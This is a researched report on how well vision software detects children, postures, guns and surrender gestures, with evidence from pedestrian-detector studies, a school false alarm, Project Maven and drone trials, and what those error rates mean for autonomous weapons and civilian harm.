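Researchers test a pedestrian detector by comparing the boxes it draws round people in street images with boxes that annotators have drawn by hand. A pedestrian normally counts as found if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, so it measures only false negatives and excludes false positives, such as boxes drawn round lamp posts.

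*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) found that the leading algorithms of the time did clearly worse on children than on adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that they missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Most of those algorithms relied on visual features that programmers designed by hand, and neural networks have since replaced them.

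In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with eight neural-network detectors, four for general objects and four specialised in pedestrians. They used 8,311 street images from four collections shot in Europe and the United States. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians as children or adults, and a third person helped to settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children.

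On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children. Every detector missed a larger share of children than adults on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset combinations.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Children's rate divided by adults' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | general | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
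| Faster RCNN | general | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | general | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | general | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The two best detectors missed the fewest children, but their miss rates for children and adults were also the most unequal. Cascade RCNN missed one adult in twenty and more than one child in four. A developer who looked only at its overall miss rate, which works out at a little under 6%, would hardly notice the difference, because children made up only 3% of the labelled pedestrians.

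The specialised detectors did surprisingly worse than the general ones. On the American images, CSP missed more than 60% of pedestrians, while Faster RCNN missed about 5%. Distribution shift may be part of the reason. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who tested some of the same detectors, used versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN trained on German street scenes from the CityPersons collection. If Li and colleagues used the same versions, the American images would have differed from the training data.

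King's College London announced an early version of the research on 23 August 2023 under the headline *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*. The revised paper supports only the claim about children. The early version found a gap of 19.67 points between adults and children and 7.52 points between light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians, according to *Greater risk of being hit*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. In the revised paper, which has the same number of images and labels, the age gap is slightly larger, but the skin-tone gap has shrunk to 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant.

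Nobody in the study knew the pedestrians' real ages, so "child" means someone who looked like a child to the annotators. They would probably have labelled a tall fifteen-year-old an adult. Their age labels agreed closely, scoring between 0.83 and 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People can evidently sort pedestrians by apparent age in a fairly clear picture, although two annotators can agree and both be wrong.

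Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are small. In their images, both the missed pedestrians and the children had small bounding boxes. But the researchers did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so the cause could also be that the training images included few children. A longer lens or a closer approach would solve the problem if size is the only cause, at least for anyone in plain view. But if the detectors were trained mostly on images of adults, a child who fills the picture could still be harder to detect, and developers would need more images of children.

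The detectors missed more people at night than by day. The share of adults they missed rose from 18.80% to 37.72%, and the share of children from 41.25% to 63.20%. At night they also missed more women (36.57%) than men (33.20%), although there was almost no gap by day. The night figure for children is based on only about 70 children, so it is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

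### Neither target nor bystander

A weapon can't match a target profile to a person its software hasn't detected, so a child the software misses won't be selected as the target. But the child can still be harmed if the weapon attacks something else nearby. The software won't include the child in any count of bystanders, and a rule against firing near civilians will be applied as if the child weren't there.

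Suppose an autonomous weapon may attack a military lorry only if its software detects fewer than twelve other people around it, and ten adults and ten children are standing there. At the average rates that Li and colleagues measured, the software would detect about eight adults and six children by day, fourteen people in total, and the weapon would hold fire. By night it would detect about six adults and four children, ten in total, and the weapon would attack. These rates come from cameras on cars, and the rates for a drone would differ. But if the drone's software also missed people more often in the dark, its count would still be too low, and children would make up too small a share of it.

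These tests don't measure the mistake in Human Rights Watch's toy-gun scenario, where the software detects the children but labels them as armed. Pedestrian detectors have no separate class for children, so a box marked "person" round a child counts as fully correct. Li and colleagues also could not calculate a false-positive rate for each group, because they had labelled only the clearest pedestrians, and a box that matched no label might still have contained a real person.

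The test's 50-pixel minimum is another limit, because it would have excluded both the adult (35 pixels) and the child (24 pixels) in the earlier illustration. All eight detectors also recognise a fixed list of object types. None is a vision-language model, a newer kind of system that can answer a question such as "is this person a child?" in words, so the results do not show how such a model would handle small figures.

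### Standing still behind a wall

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested whether a person's posture, rather than age, affects the chance of being detected. Their dataset was much larger, with 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, all more than 60 pixels tall in the images. Earlier annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as the knees, wrists and eyes, and recorded which were hidden. The researchers used these marks to calculate whether the person's legs were together or apart, whether an elbow was sharply bent, and which way the person was facing. They then ran eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector released in 2025. They had trained one of the three further on pedestrians.

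With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with a bent elbow. It was also 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from the front, and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. These differences are all fairly small, but they kept the same direction when the researchers left out everyone under 110 pixels, so small figures in the images can't be the only cause.

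The miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose. On a street, parked cars are the usual cause of hidden legs. In a war, a trench, a low wall or standing crops could hide the legs of a soldier who gets up to surrender, so that the camera sees only his upper body. Software that looks for a person first and then examines their posture can't register his raised hands if it fails to detect him. The test had no category for raised arms, so it doesn't show whether they would make him easier or harder to detect.

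The researchers also varied the confidence threshold. The table gives the share of pedestrians that three of the detectors missed.

| Confidence threshold | Cascade R-CNN | F2DNet | YOLOv12-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 0.50 | 8.1% | 20.1% | 27.5% |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 39.5% | 51.3% |

YOLOv12-X draws a box around nearly 95% of pedestrians, but at a confidence threshold of 0.75 it discards about half of them. A designer has good reason to set a high threshold for firing at a person, to avoid false targets. But if the same threshold also decided who counts as a bystander, it would remove real civilians from the count. A single threshold can't serve both purposes well, because a doubtful detection should make the weapon less likely to attack either the person in the box or anything beside them.

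Cascade R-CNN, an older design, had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between postures. Its developers had trained it on large and varied datasets and then on pedestrians. YOLOv12-X, the newest detector, had no special training on pedestrians, so the comparison is not quite fair, but a buyer could easily make the same choice and use the most recent general model without further training.

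### How a detector uses the body to find a gun

A handgun in a security video may be only a dark smudge in someone's fist. The person's body is easier to see, and people tend to stand in a recognisable way when they aim. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector that uses both the person's pose and the gun's appearance.

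The detector first uses a program called OpenPose to estimate the position of 25 points on each body and join them into a stick figure. It then uses the elbow and wrist positions to estimate where each hand is, and crops that part of the image. One neural network checks the cropped image for the appearance of a gun. A second examines the stick figure, which is rescaled to remove the effect of distance from the camera. The detector combines the two results, using a weighting learned during training, and labels the hand as holding a gun or not.

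To see what the stick figure contributes, the researchers also ran a version that examined only the hand. They used two sets of 300 images with about one handgun per image. The first set came from the same collection of twelve YouTube videos as some of the training images, although no image appeared in both. The second came from a separate collection of people holding handguns in realistic surveillance scenes, which the detector had never met. The published rates, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, convert to these numbers:

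| Test images | What the detector used | Guns found | Guns missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same videos as training | hand only | 219 | 78 | 6 |
| Same videos as training | hand and pose | 249 | 48 | 22 |
| Unfamiliar surveillance scenes | hand only | 61 | 239 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar surveillance scenes | hand and pose | 101 | 199 | 11 |

On the first set, adding pose information helped the detector find 30 more guns but also raised 16 more false alarms. In one false alarm, a man's posture and the object in his right hand together misled the detector, while the version that used only the image of his hand made no mistake.

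Adding pose information did not make up for the accuracy lost when the scene changed. The combined detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that summarises performance over all thresholds, fell from 83.85 to 34.68. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in lighting, camera angle and image distortion. When they shrank the first set of images to half size to simulate distance, the combined detector's score rose slightly, to 87.80, while that of YOLOv3, which looked only for the weapon, dropped from 61.42 to 46.93. But the original video was sharp, and even at half size its images were much clearer than what a drone would record of someone far away.

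The small numbers of false alarms are also less reassuring than they look, because nearly every image contained a gun and the detector had few chances to be wrong about unarmed people. In a public place hardly anyone is armed, so a much larger share of its alarms would be false, as in the hypothetical village. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues warn that phones, keys and wallets may be an important source of false alarms in real use. They left out rifles and shotguns because these are larger and easier to see, so the results don't apply directly to the man with the hoe.

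### Phones, a thermometer and a book

Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025), in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, tried the same idea with newer software at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Their first detector, which was trained on 400 images and used no pose information, labelled a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer as guns. In another example, a detector without pose information mistook a student's book for a gun, and adding pose information corrected the mistake.

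The paper concludes that pose greatly reduces false identifications, the reverse of what Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues counted. The earlier count is stronger evidence. The paper's one example of a corrected false alarm, on a book, shows that pose can remove such errors but not how often it adds them. The final detector scored much better than the previous version, but it had also learned from about twenty times as many images, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from pose. Only 50 of the 9,500 images in the collection appear as a separate group of harmless scenes, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for such scenes.

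The final system adds a rule that displays "Threat Detected!" when the distance between a hand and the centre of a gun is less than, for instance, half the width of the box around the gun. This shows only that someone is holding the object. The researchers leave to future work the problem of telling aggressors from victims in complicated scenes.

Neither group tested toy guns. Their designs suggest that analyzing pose would help little with toy guns and might make errors more likely. Pose can help a system recognize that a student holding a book is unarmed, because people don't usually hold books like pistols. But a child playing soldier holds a toy gun like a real one, so both the object and the posture could lead a system to mistake the toy for a real gun. Neither system uses the wider cues that could correct this mistake. An enemy may also try to deceive a detector, which none of these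 tests measured.

### A snack bag in Maryland

One evening in October 2025, a 16-year-old was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Minutes after he put the empty bag in his pocket, several police officers were pointing guns at him, The Baltimore Banner reported. He raised his hands. The officers handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

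The school system uses Omnilert software to search its security camera images for guns. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the mistake on the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the boy was holding it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The boy said in an interview quoted by ABC 17 News that he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". If so, his grip may have looked rather like a grip on a pistol. He thought the picture police showed him looked like a bag of chips.

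The people whose job was to check the alert got it right. The school system's timeline, which The Baltimore Banner published, runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff and a state official review the image and cancel the alert. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
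| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive, having heard of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The software had sent the alert to school staff and the reviewers at the same time. The principal did not know that the reviewers had cancelled it, and passed it on eleven minutes later. The officers in the patrol cars therefore received it as a report from a school principal rather than an uncertain software detection. Human review is often the first remedy proposed for such errors, and here the reviewers caught the error within two minutes. The review still failed to protect the boy because people could act on the alert without waiting for it, and because the cancellation did not reach everyone who had received the alert.

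Both the company and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. That is true in the sense that the software, as Just Security described it, is meant to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the decision to a person. The designers therefore expected false alarms, and the number of cameras makes them hard to avoid. The school system had about 7,000 at the time by most accounts, or 9,500 according to a later state report that The Baltimore Banner described. If each of 7,000 cameras supplied one image a minute for ten hours a day, the software would check 4.2 million images daily. Even if it wrongly flagged only one in a million, it would raise about four false alarms a day, in schools where a real gun may not appear for months.

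The boy is Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and rejected that explanation, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The AI Incident Database, a public register of reported failures, lists another alert from the same company's software in the same school system, at Parkville High School on 7 November 2025. Police searched the building and found no weapon.

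### Acting violent for a drone

*Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018) describes a drone system meant to pick out violent people in public places. The researchers had to make their own training images, so they filmed 25 people aged 18 to 25 from a small drone at heights of 2, 4, 6 and 8 m. Their Aerial Violent Individual dataset has 2,000 images containing 10,863 human figures, of which 5,124 are punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking or strangling someone.

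A detector first finds the people in an image, and it found 97.2% of them. A neural network then marks 14 points on each body, and a simpler program uses the angles between the limbs to classify the person as committing one of the five violent acts or as neutral. The system classified 88.8% of people correctly. It was most accurate for kicking (94%) and least accurate for shooting (82%), which it could confuse with strangling because both involve stretching out the arms. Accuracy fell from 94.1% when an image had one violent person to 84.0% when it had five.

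The network was least accurate at locating wrists. It placed shoulders within five pixels of the correct position about 95% of the time and elbows about 85%, but wrists only about 60%. Wrists are among the most important points for telling a fighter from someone who has surrendered, because their position shows whether a person is aiming a gun, carrying it or holding their hands above their head.

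The accuracy figure also comes from favourable conditions. The researchers divided the human figures in the images at random between training and testing, so the test images almost certainly showed actors, and probably places, that were also in the training images. The drone was also close to the people it filmed. Based on the camera's published specifications, an adult would appear about 124 pixels tall at 10 m and about 12 pixels tall at 100 m. The paper gives the accuracy for each violent act, but not how many peaceful people the system labelled as violent, an error that would kill civilians if a weapon relied on the system.

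The youngest actor was 18, so the dataset contains no children, and the system's accuracy with children is unknown. Every image labelled "shooting" shows an actor pretending to shoot, so a child who does the same in play would be a correct match by the standards of the training data. More images of this kind, even with children in them, would not teach the system to tell a game from an attack unless labellers marked which was which and the images contained a visible difference.

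### Signals to an aircraft

In the test closest to a surrender, people signal to a drone with their arms. For *UAV-GESTURE*, Perera, Law and Chahl (2019) filmed 13 gestures from a manual of signals for directing aircraft and helicopters, such as "hover", "land" and "move to left". They produced 119 video clips, about 25 minutes in total. Eight people took part, but the researchers count ten actors because two came back on another day in different clothes. None was a professional. Each watched someone else make the signal, then copied it for the drone.

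The software tested on the clips tracks the hands, upper body and whole figure from frame to frame, and uses their appearance and movement to choose one of the 13 gestures. It was right 91.9% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. This supports Sparrow's view that machines could learn a small set of conventional signals and, to some extent, Wood's claim that a surrender is a recognisable pattern. Like the people in these clips, a surrendering soldier wants the drone to recognise his gesture.

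The filming conditions were much easier than those on a battlefield. The drone hovered in front of one person, who stood in full view on a road through a wheat field, near the middle of a high-definition picture. Perera and colleagues chose a low, slow flight to keep as much detail of the body as they could. They point out that movement and vibration blur the picture, and that a camera looking straight down distorts the body badly. Okutama-Action, another collection they describe, was filmed from heights of 10 to 45 m, and some of its videos have this distortion.

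The clips also give the software more time than the small drone in the earlier example would have. An average clip lasts 12.5 seconds and shows the person repeating the gesture at least five times, and the software uses all the frames before it classifies the gesture. The drone had about two and a half seconds left when a man's arms might first become recognisable. A test of that situation would have to cut the clips short and measure how accuracy drops as the software receives less of each gesture.

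Neither the 13 gestures nor the classes in the Aerial Violent Individual dataset include surrender. Perera and colleagues compare their gesture collection with eight earlier ones, and list none of them as made for recognising surrender. Software that could choose only from the 13 gestures would label a soldier with his hands up as whichever aircraft signal looked most similar, unless its designers had added a way to reject gestures it had not learned.

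## Military trials of target recognition

Armed forces can test recognition software on the equipment and terrain it will encounter in war, but they publish few of their results. Most published figures come from an officer's remarks, a journalist's sources or a manufacturer, usually without the number of images or a definition of an error. The targets in these trials were mostly tanks, missiles and other military equipment. The main exception is the US programme Project Maven, which has used software to detect people in drone video since its first deployment in 2017.

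### Where the 60% figure comes from

Military Times reported in 2026 that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate drops below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The article, about the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, took these figures from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg story. OODA Loop's summary of that story, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, appeared on 29 February 2024, so the measurements are more than two and a half years old.

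In the original comparison, soldiers recognised a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's rate falling to around 30% in snow. Another article, *‘We want to use it for everything’*, reports a broadly similar drop but links it to deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. It also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven.

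If Maven recognises 60% of tanks, it misses or misnames two in five. These errors are false negatives. The figure doesn't measure false positives, such as a lorry or a barn labelled as a tank. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives a rough idea of how common those are. Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed.

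If 50 tanks were spread over 100 square kilometres, Maven would find 30 of them at the published rates and also make 1,000 incorrect detections, so only about 3% of its detections would be real tanks. The share would probably be higher among detections labelled as tanks, because the incorrect detections presumably include other kinds of object. The two rates may also come from different versions of the software. Even so, a 60% detection rate doesn't mean that 60% of the labels on an operator's screen are right.

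Newer accounts don't update the comparison. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes Maven's target recognition, which produces the labels, from the Maven Smart System, the map display on which people check the labels and can order strikes. CSIS says the display's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but the assessment of those exercises measured productivity. It found that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. A small team can process far more targets without the labels becoming more accurate, and CSIS gives no accuracy figure.

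The first exercises used easy targets. In summer 2020, a program searched satellite images of Fort Liberty, an army base in North Carolina, and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, according to OODA Loop. Soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A trial later that year used an inflatable tank in the open, according to the Army Times article *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

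### People in front of a jungle

Accounts of Maven's early accuracy differ. The first version, which analysed video from small ScanEagle drones, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week in the Middle East, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that special forces in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, although more than half of its detections were wrong.

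These numbers need not conflict. If 100 people are in view, and the software draws boxes round 80 of them and round 100 bushes and rocks, it has found 80% of the people, but more than half of its boxes are wrong. This is only one possible explanation, because neither account defines its measure and the places also differed.

General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, gave another reason in remarks quoted by UAS Vision. His team had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, but the place they deployed it might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. He thought it was important to refine the software during its first five days in a new location.

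The clearest military example of distribution shift involving people comes from Manson's book. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, because the background was dense green vegetation rather than dry, yellowish earth. The software had probably learned something about the background as well as the people. Earlier versions had labelled trees as people and clouds as flying school buses.

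The same book describes a case that favours the software. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. One clip chosen afterwards doesn't show how often this would happen, but it shows how a detector could protect a bystander whom a tired or busy person overlooks. Maven only had to detect a person, because anyone walking into the strike area was a reason to stop. If an autonomous weapon were searching for people to attack, the same detection would make the shepherd a possible target, and the software would have to determine whether he was a fighter.

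### A missile from an unfamiliar angle

A detector's confidence scores can be high even when it performs badly. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of experimental target-recognition software, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence scores implied that it was right 90% of the time.

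The system's confidence scores were badly calibrated. A weapon with the 0.80 threshold from the hoe example would presumably have accepted most of these labels, although three in four were wrong. Raising the threshold would have helped little unless the correct labels had noticeably higher scores than the wrong ones. Simpson blamed the training data.

Military Times later described the 25% as performance in real conditions, although Simpson had described a test. His figures are approximate, he did not say how many images were used, and none of the targets was a person. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his description doesn't show how much each change affected the result.

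The shortage of varied training images would be hard to fix. Companies that build driverless cars can film more pedestrians from more angles, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead footage and very little of anything else. They also can't easily photograph another country's missiles, and footage of soldiers surrendering to a drone is presumably even rarer. Some researchers fill the gaps with synthetic data, which are artificial images generated from real ones.

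### Camouflage and a moving vehicle in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian maker of semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, when targets are in the open. His estimate is not backed by published counts and does not separate people from vehicles, but it deserves some weight because a manufacturer has little reason to understate what his product can do.

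When fighters hide, a detector misses more of them, and a larger share of its alarms can be false. Civilians have no camouflage and often no reason to hide. If camouflage cut the number of fighters flagged in the hypothetical village from 19 to eight, while the 49 false positives stayed the same, 14% of the detector's flags would be correct, down from 28%. Matviyuk says that, to keep civilians from being hit, an operator always gives the command to strike.

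Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence companies, tested automatic guidance on a larger scale in September 2026. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that seven companies entered multirotor drones that could carry at least 2 kg. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock onto it from at least 500 m and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed and were recommended for procurement.

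The result is good evidence that several manufacturers can make a drone follow and hit a vehicle without a pilot steering it, but much weaker evidence about recognition. The published accounts mention no people near the target, and no ambulance, tractor or civilian car that the drone had to leave alone. They also don't give each company's hit rate, and a drone that hit only half the time would still have an even chance of passing.

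A bystander would be very small in the image at the distance where the drone locks on. With the camera from the trench example, each pixel would cover 50 cm at 500 m. A 6 m vehicle would be 12 pixels long, an adult standing beside it three or four pixels high, and a child about two. The real drones may have had longer lenses, but the accounts describe no attempt to detect people near the vehicle and no rule for turning away.

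The ministry says that people decide when to use force, and LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) also reports this. That policy limits what the test can prove. The pilot's hands were off the controls and nobody corrected the drone's final approach, but the organisers had put one intended target in front of it. The test did not require the drone to determine whether an unfamiliar vehicle, or the people in it, could lawfully be attacked.

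### What the Athena display claims to recognise

Researchers in Australia have studied how soldiers use decision-support software. Athena AI, a commercial Australian system of this kind, draws boxes round vehicles, people and the objects they carry, and labels each one. McLaughlin (2023) reports in *Gunning for an edge* that it can also recognise protected symbols such as the red cross, and detect whether people are standing, lying down or holding up their hands as if surrendering.

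Few other military systems come with such a claim about surrender, but McLaughlin gives no accuracy figure for it. Raised hands are also only part of how a person signals surrender, since a soldier with a rifle slung across his chest might raise his hands, and so might someone waving to a friend.

McLaughlin was describing a small pilot study by the University of New South Wales (UNSW) at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Officer cadets watched filmed scenarios without Athena on one day and with it on the next, so any improvement on the second day might have come from practice. One of the researchers wanted to know how soldiers would react when the system labels something a gun although it "might actually be a camera with a big lens".

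The software can also fail to label a real gun. In *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, a poster on the pilot, Molloy, Huybers and colleagues say that recognition will fail in some cases if weapons have unusual colours, but they don't say how often. They give the example of US Army instructions for painting M16 and M4 rifles in camouflage colours, most of which are not black. A detector that has learned to associate rifles with the colour black could miss a soldier's sand-coloured rifle and still label a child's black plastic copy as a gun.

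### Shoot or hold fire

The pilot suggested that labels had some influence on decisions, so the UNSW team ran a more careful experiment in 2024, described in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The team tested 54 cadets in August and another 27 in September. The cadets came from all three services, and most were men in their third year. Four of the 81 had combat experience, and ten had operated a remote weapon.

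Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 m from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Cadets moved the crosshair with a mouse and clicked to fire. They learned in the briefing that armed civilians lived in the area, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. They could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

The researchers filmed actors in two settings. In the first, someone in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. In the second, a man or a woman walked past a colleague and produced a gun or a phone. The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The researchers wrote the labels in the style of Athena's display, so the experiment tested how cadets responded to labels, not how accurate Athena was.

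These combinations made 24 clips of about 20 seconds, and each cadet saw 12 in random order. The correct response was to shoot if the person produced a rifle or gun and to hold fire if the person produced a camera or phone. Labels made no difference in the first round. The researchers suspected the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the video for the second group.

Cadets decided correctly in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round.

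| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper presents these as results for the first setting, but they average out at the overall scores, so they probably cover both.)

The object in the person's hands mattered far more. The next table gives the chance of a correct decision when the label is wrong, as predicted by the researchers' statistical model. The rifle and camera figures are for someone in military clothing.

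| Object | Correct decision | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Odd-shaped camera | hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | hold fire | 86% | 74% |

The model predicts that cadets would shoot the person with the camera in about two out of three clips, and in four out of five when the video was blurred. A correct label would hardly have helped. With one, the model's published coefficients imply about a 35% chance of holding fire in clear video and 16% in blurred video.

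In a trial by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, cadets watching clear video were right in 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire but only 68.9% of their decisions to shoot. The other 31% of their shots were at someone holding a camera or a phone, and in blurred video that share was 37%. These figures follow the paper's caption, which groups the results by what the cadets chose to do. The paper's text instead treats them as success rates for unarmed and armed people, but only the caption's reading fits the overall scores. The researchers conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, whereas these figures indicate that they shot too readily. The cadets were nearly always confident that they had decided correctly, even when they were wrong.

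### Disregarding the label or deferring to it

Much of the worry about decision-support systems concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A soldier might shoot because a label reads "gun", although he can see it's a camera, or overlook a real threat because the software did not flag it. Deferring to the software can also feel safer, because the soldier then shares the blame for any mistake. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about such systems both assume people will pay attention to them. Their experiment suggests that people may disregard the labels when they can see for themselves.

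The cadets had good reasons to distrust the labels. The briefing had told them that labels could be wrong, and about half of the ones they saw were. When only two objects are possible, a label that is wrong half the time is no more informative than a coin toss. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. They also had around 20 seconds to watch a single person, and some found the pace too slow.

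Finding no effect in such a small group is also weak evidence that labels never matter. For the rifle in blurred video, the model's estimated probability of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and the researchers could not rule out chance. They could easily have missed a smaller effect. After each blurred clip, cadets reported that correct labels had helped them 37.7% of the time and that wrong labels had hurt them 45.2% of the time, but their decisions showed no consistent pattern.

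Soldiers have also disregarded software outside the laboratory. The special forces in Somalia disconnected Maven, and TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot who turned off an AI assistant during earlier tests by the US military research agency DARPA. But Kraus quotes an officer who described approving Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have checked each one properly and agreed with it. On its busiest day in the Ukraine war, his corps passed on 267 possible targets found with Maven's help, and a reviewer working at that pace has much less time for each detection than the cadets had.

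Despite the Australian result, over-reliance is still a concern among people who review many detections quickly. The result also raises a different concern. People who disregard wrong labels are less likely to shoot someone because of a software error, but if they disregard correct ones, the software can't stop them from making their own mistakes, such as shooting the person with the odd-shaped camera.

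The same would be true of a label reading "child" or "hands raised", but neither paper reports a clip showing a child or a surrender. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with labels that are right 80% of the time, confidence scores on the screen and less time to decide. Cadets would then have good reason to trust most labels, and the experiment would show how often they still caught the wrong ones.

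## Cases from the battlefield

The researchers who tested the Australian cadets knew what each actor was holding. After a real attack, investigators have to work out what target the weapon was set to detect and who chose that target, usually from wreckage, video clips and one side's statements. Several of the cases that people cite in arguments about autonomous weapons involved a remote pilot, or an error that didn't come from a sensor.

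### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded near people who were sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* details the findings of a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Russian operators had launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line and left the software on board to choose what specifically to hit.

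The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type. It apparently navigated by comparing the ground below with stored terrain images. Near the petrol station, its software was meant to look for a type of object it had been trained to recognise, most likely propane tanks, and steer the drone into one. The drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach, before it reached that stage.

The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in each of two drones. This minicomputer for robots and machine vision starts at $249. The data was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images and the code listing what the drone should attack.

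The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. On its own it doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without an operator or a detector. The list of object types is stronger evidence that software chose the target, but it shows only what the software could detect, not what it had locked onto in the drone's last seconds.

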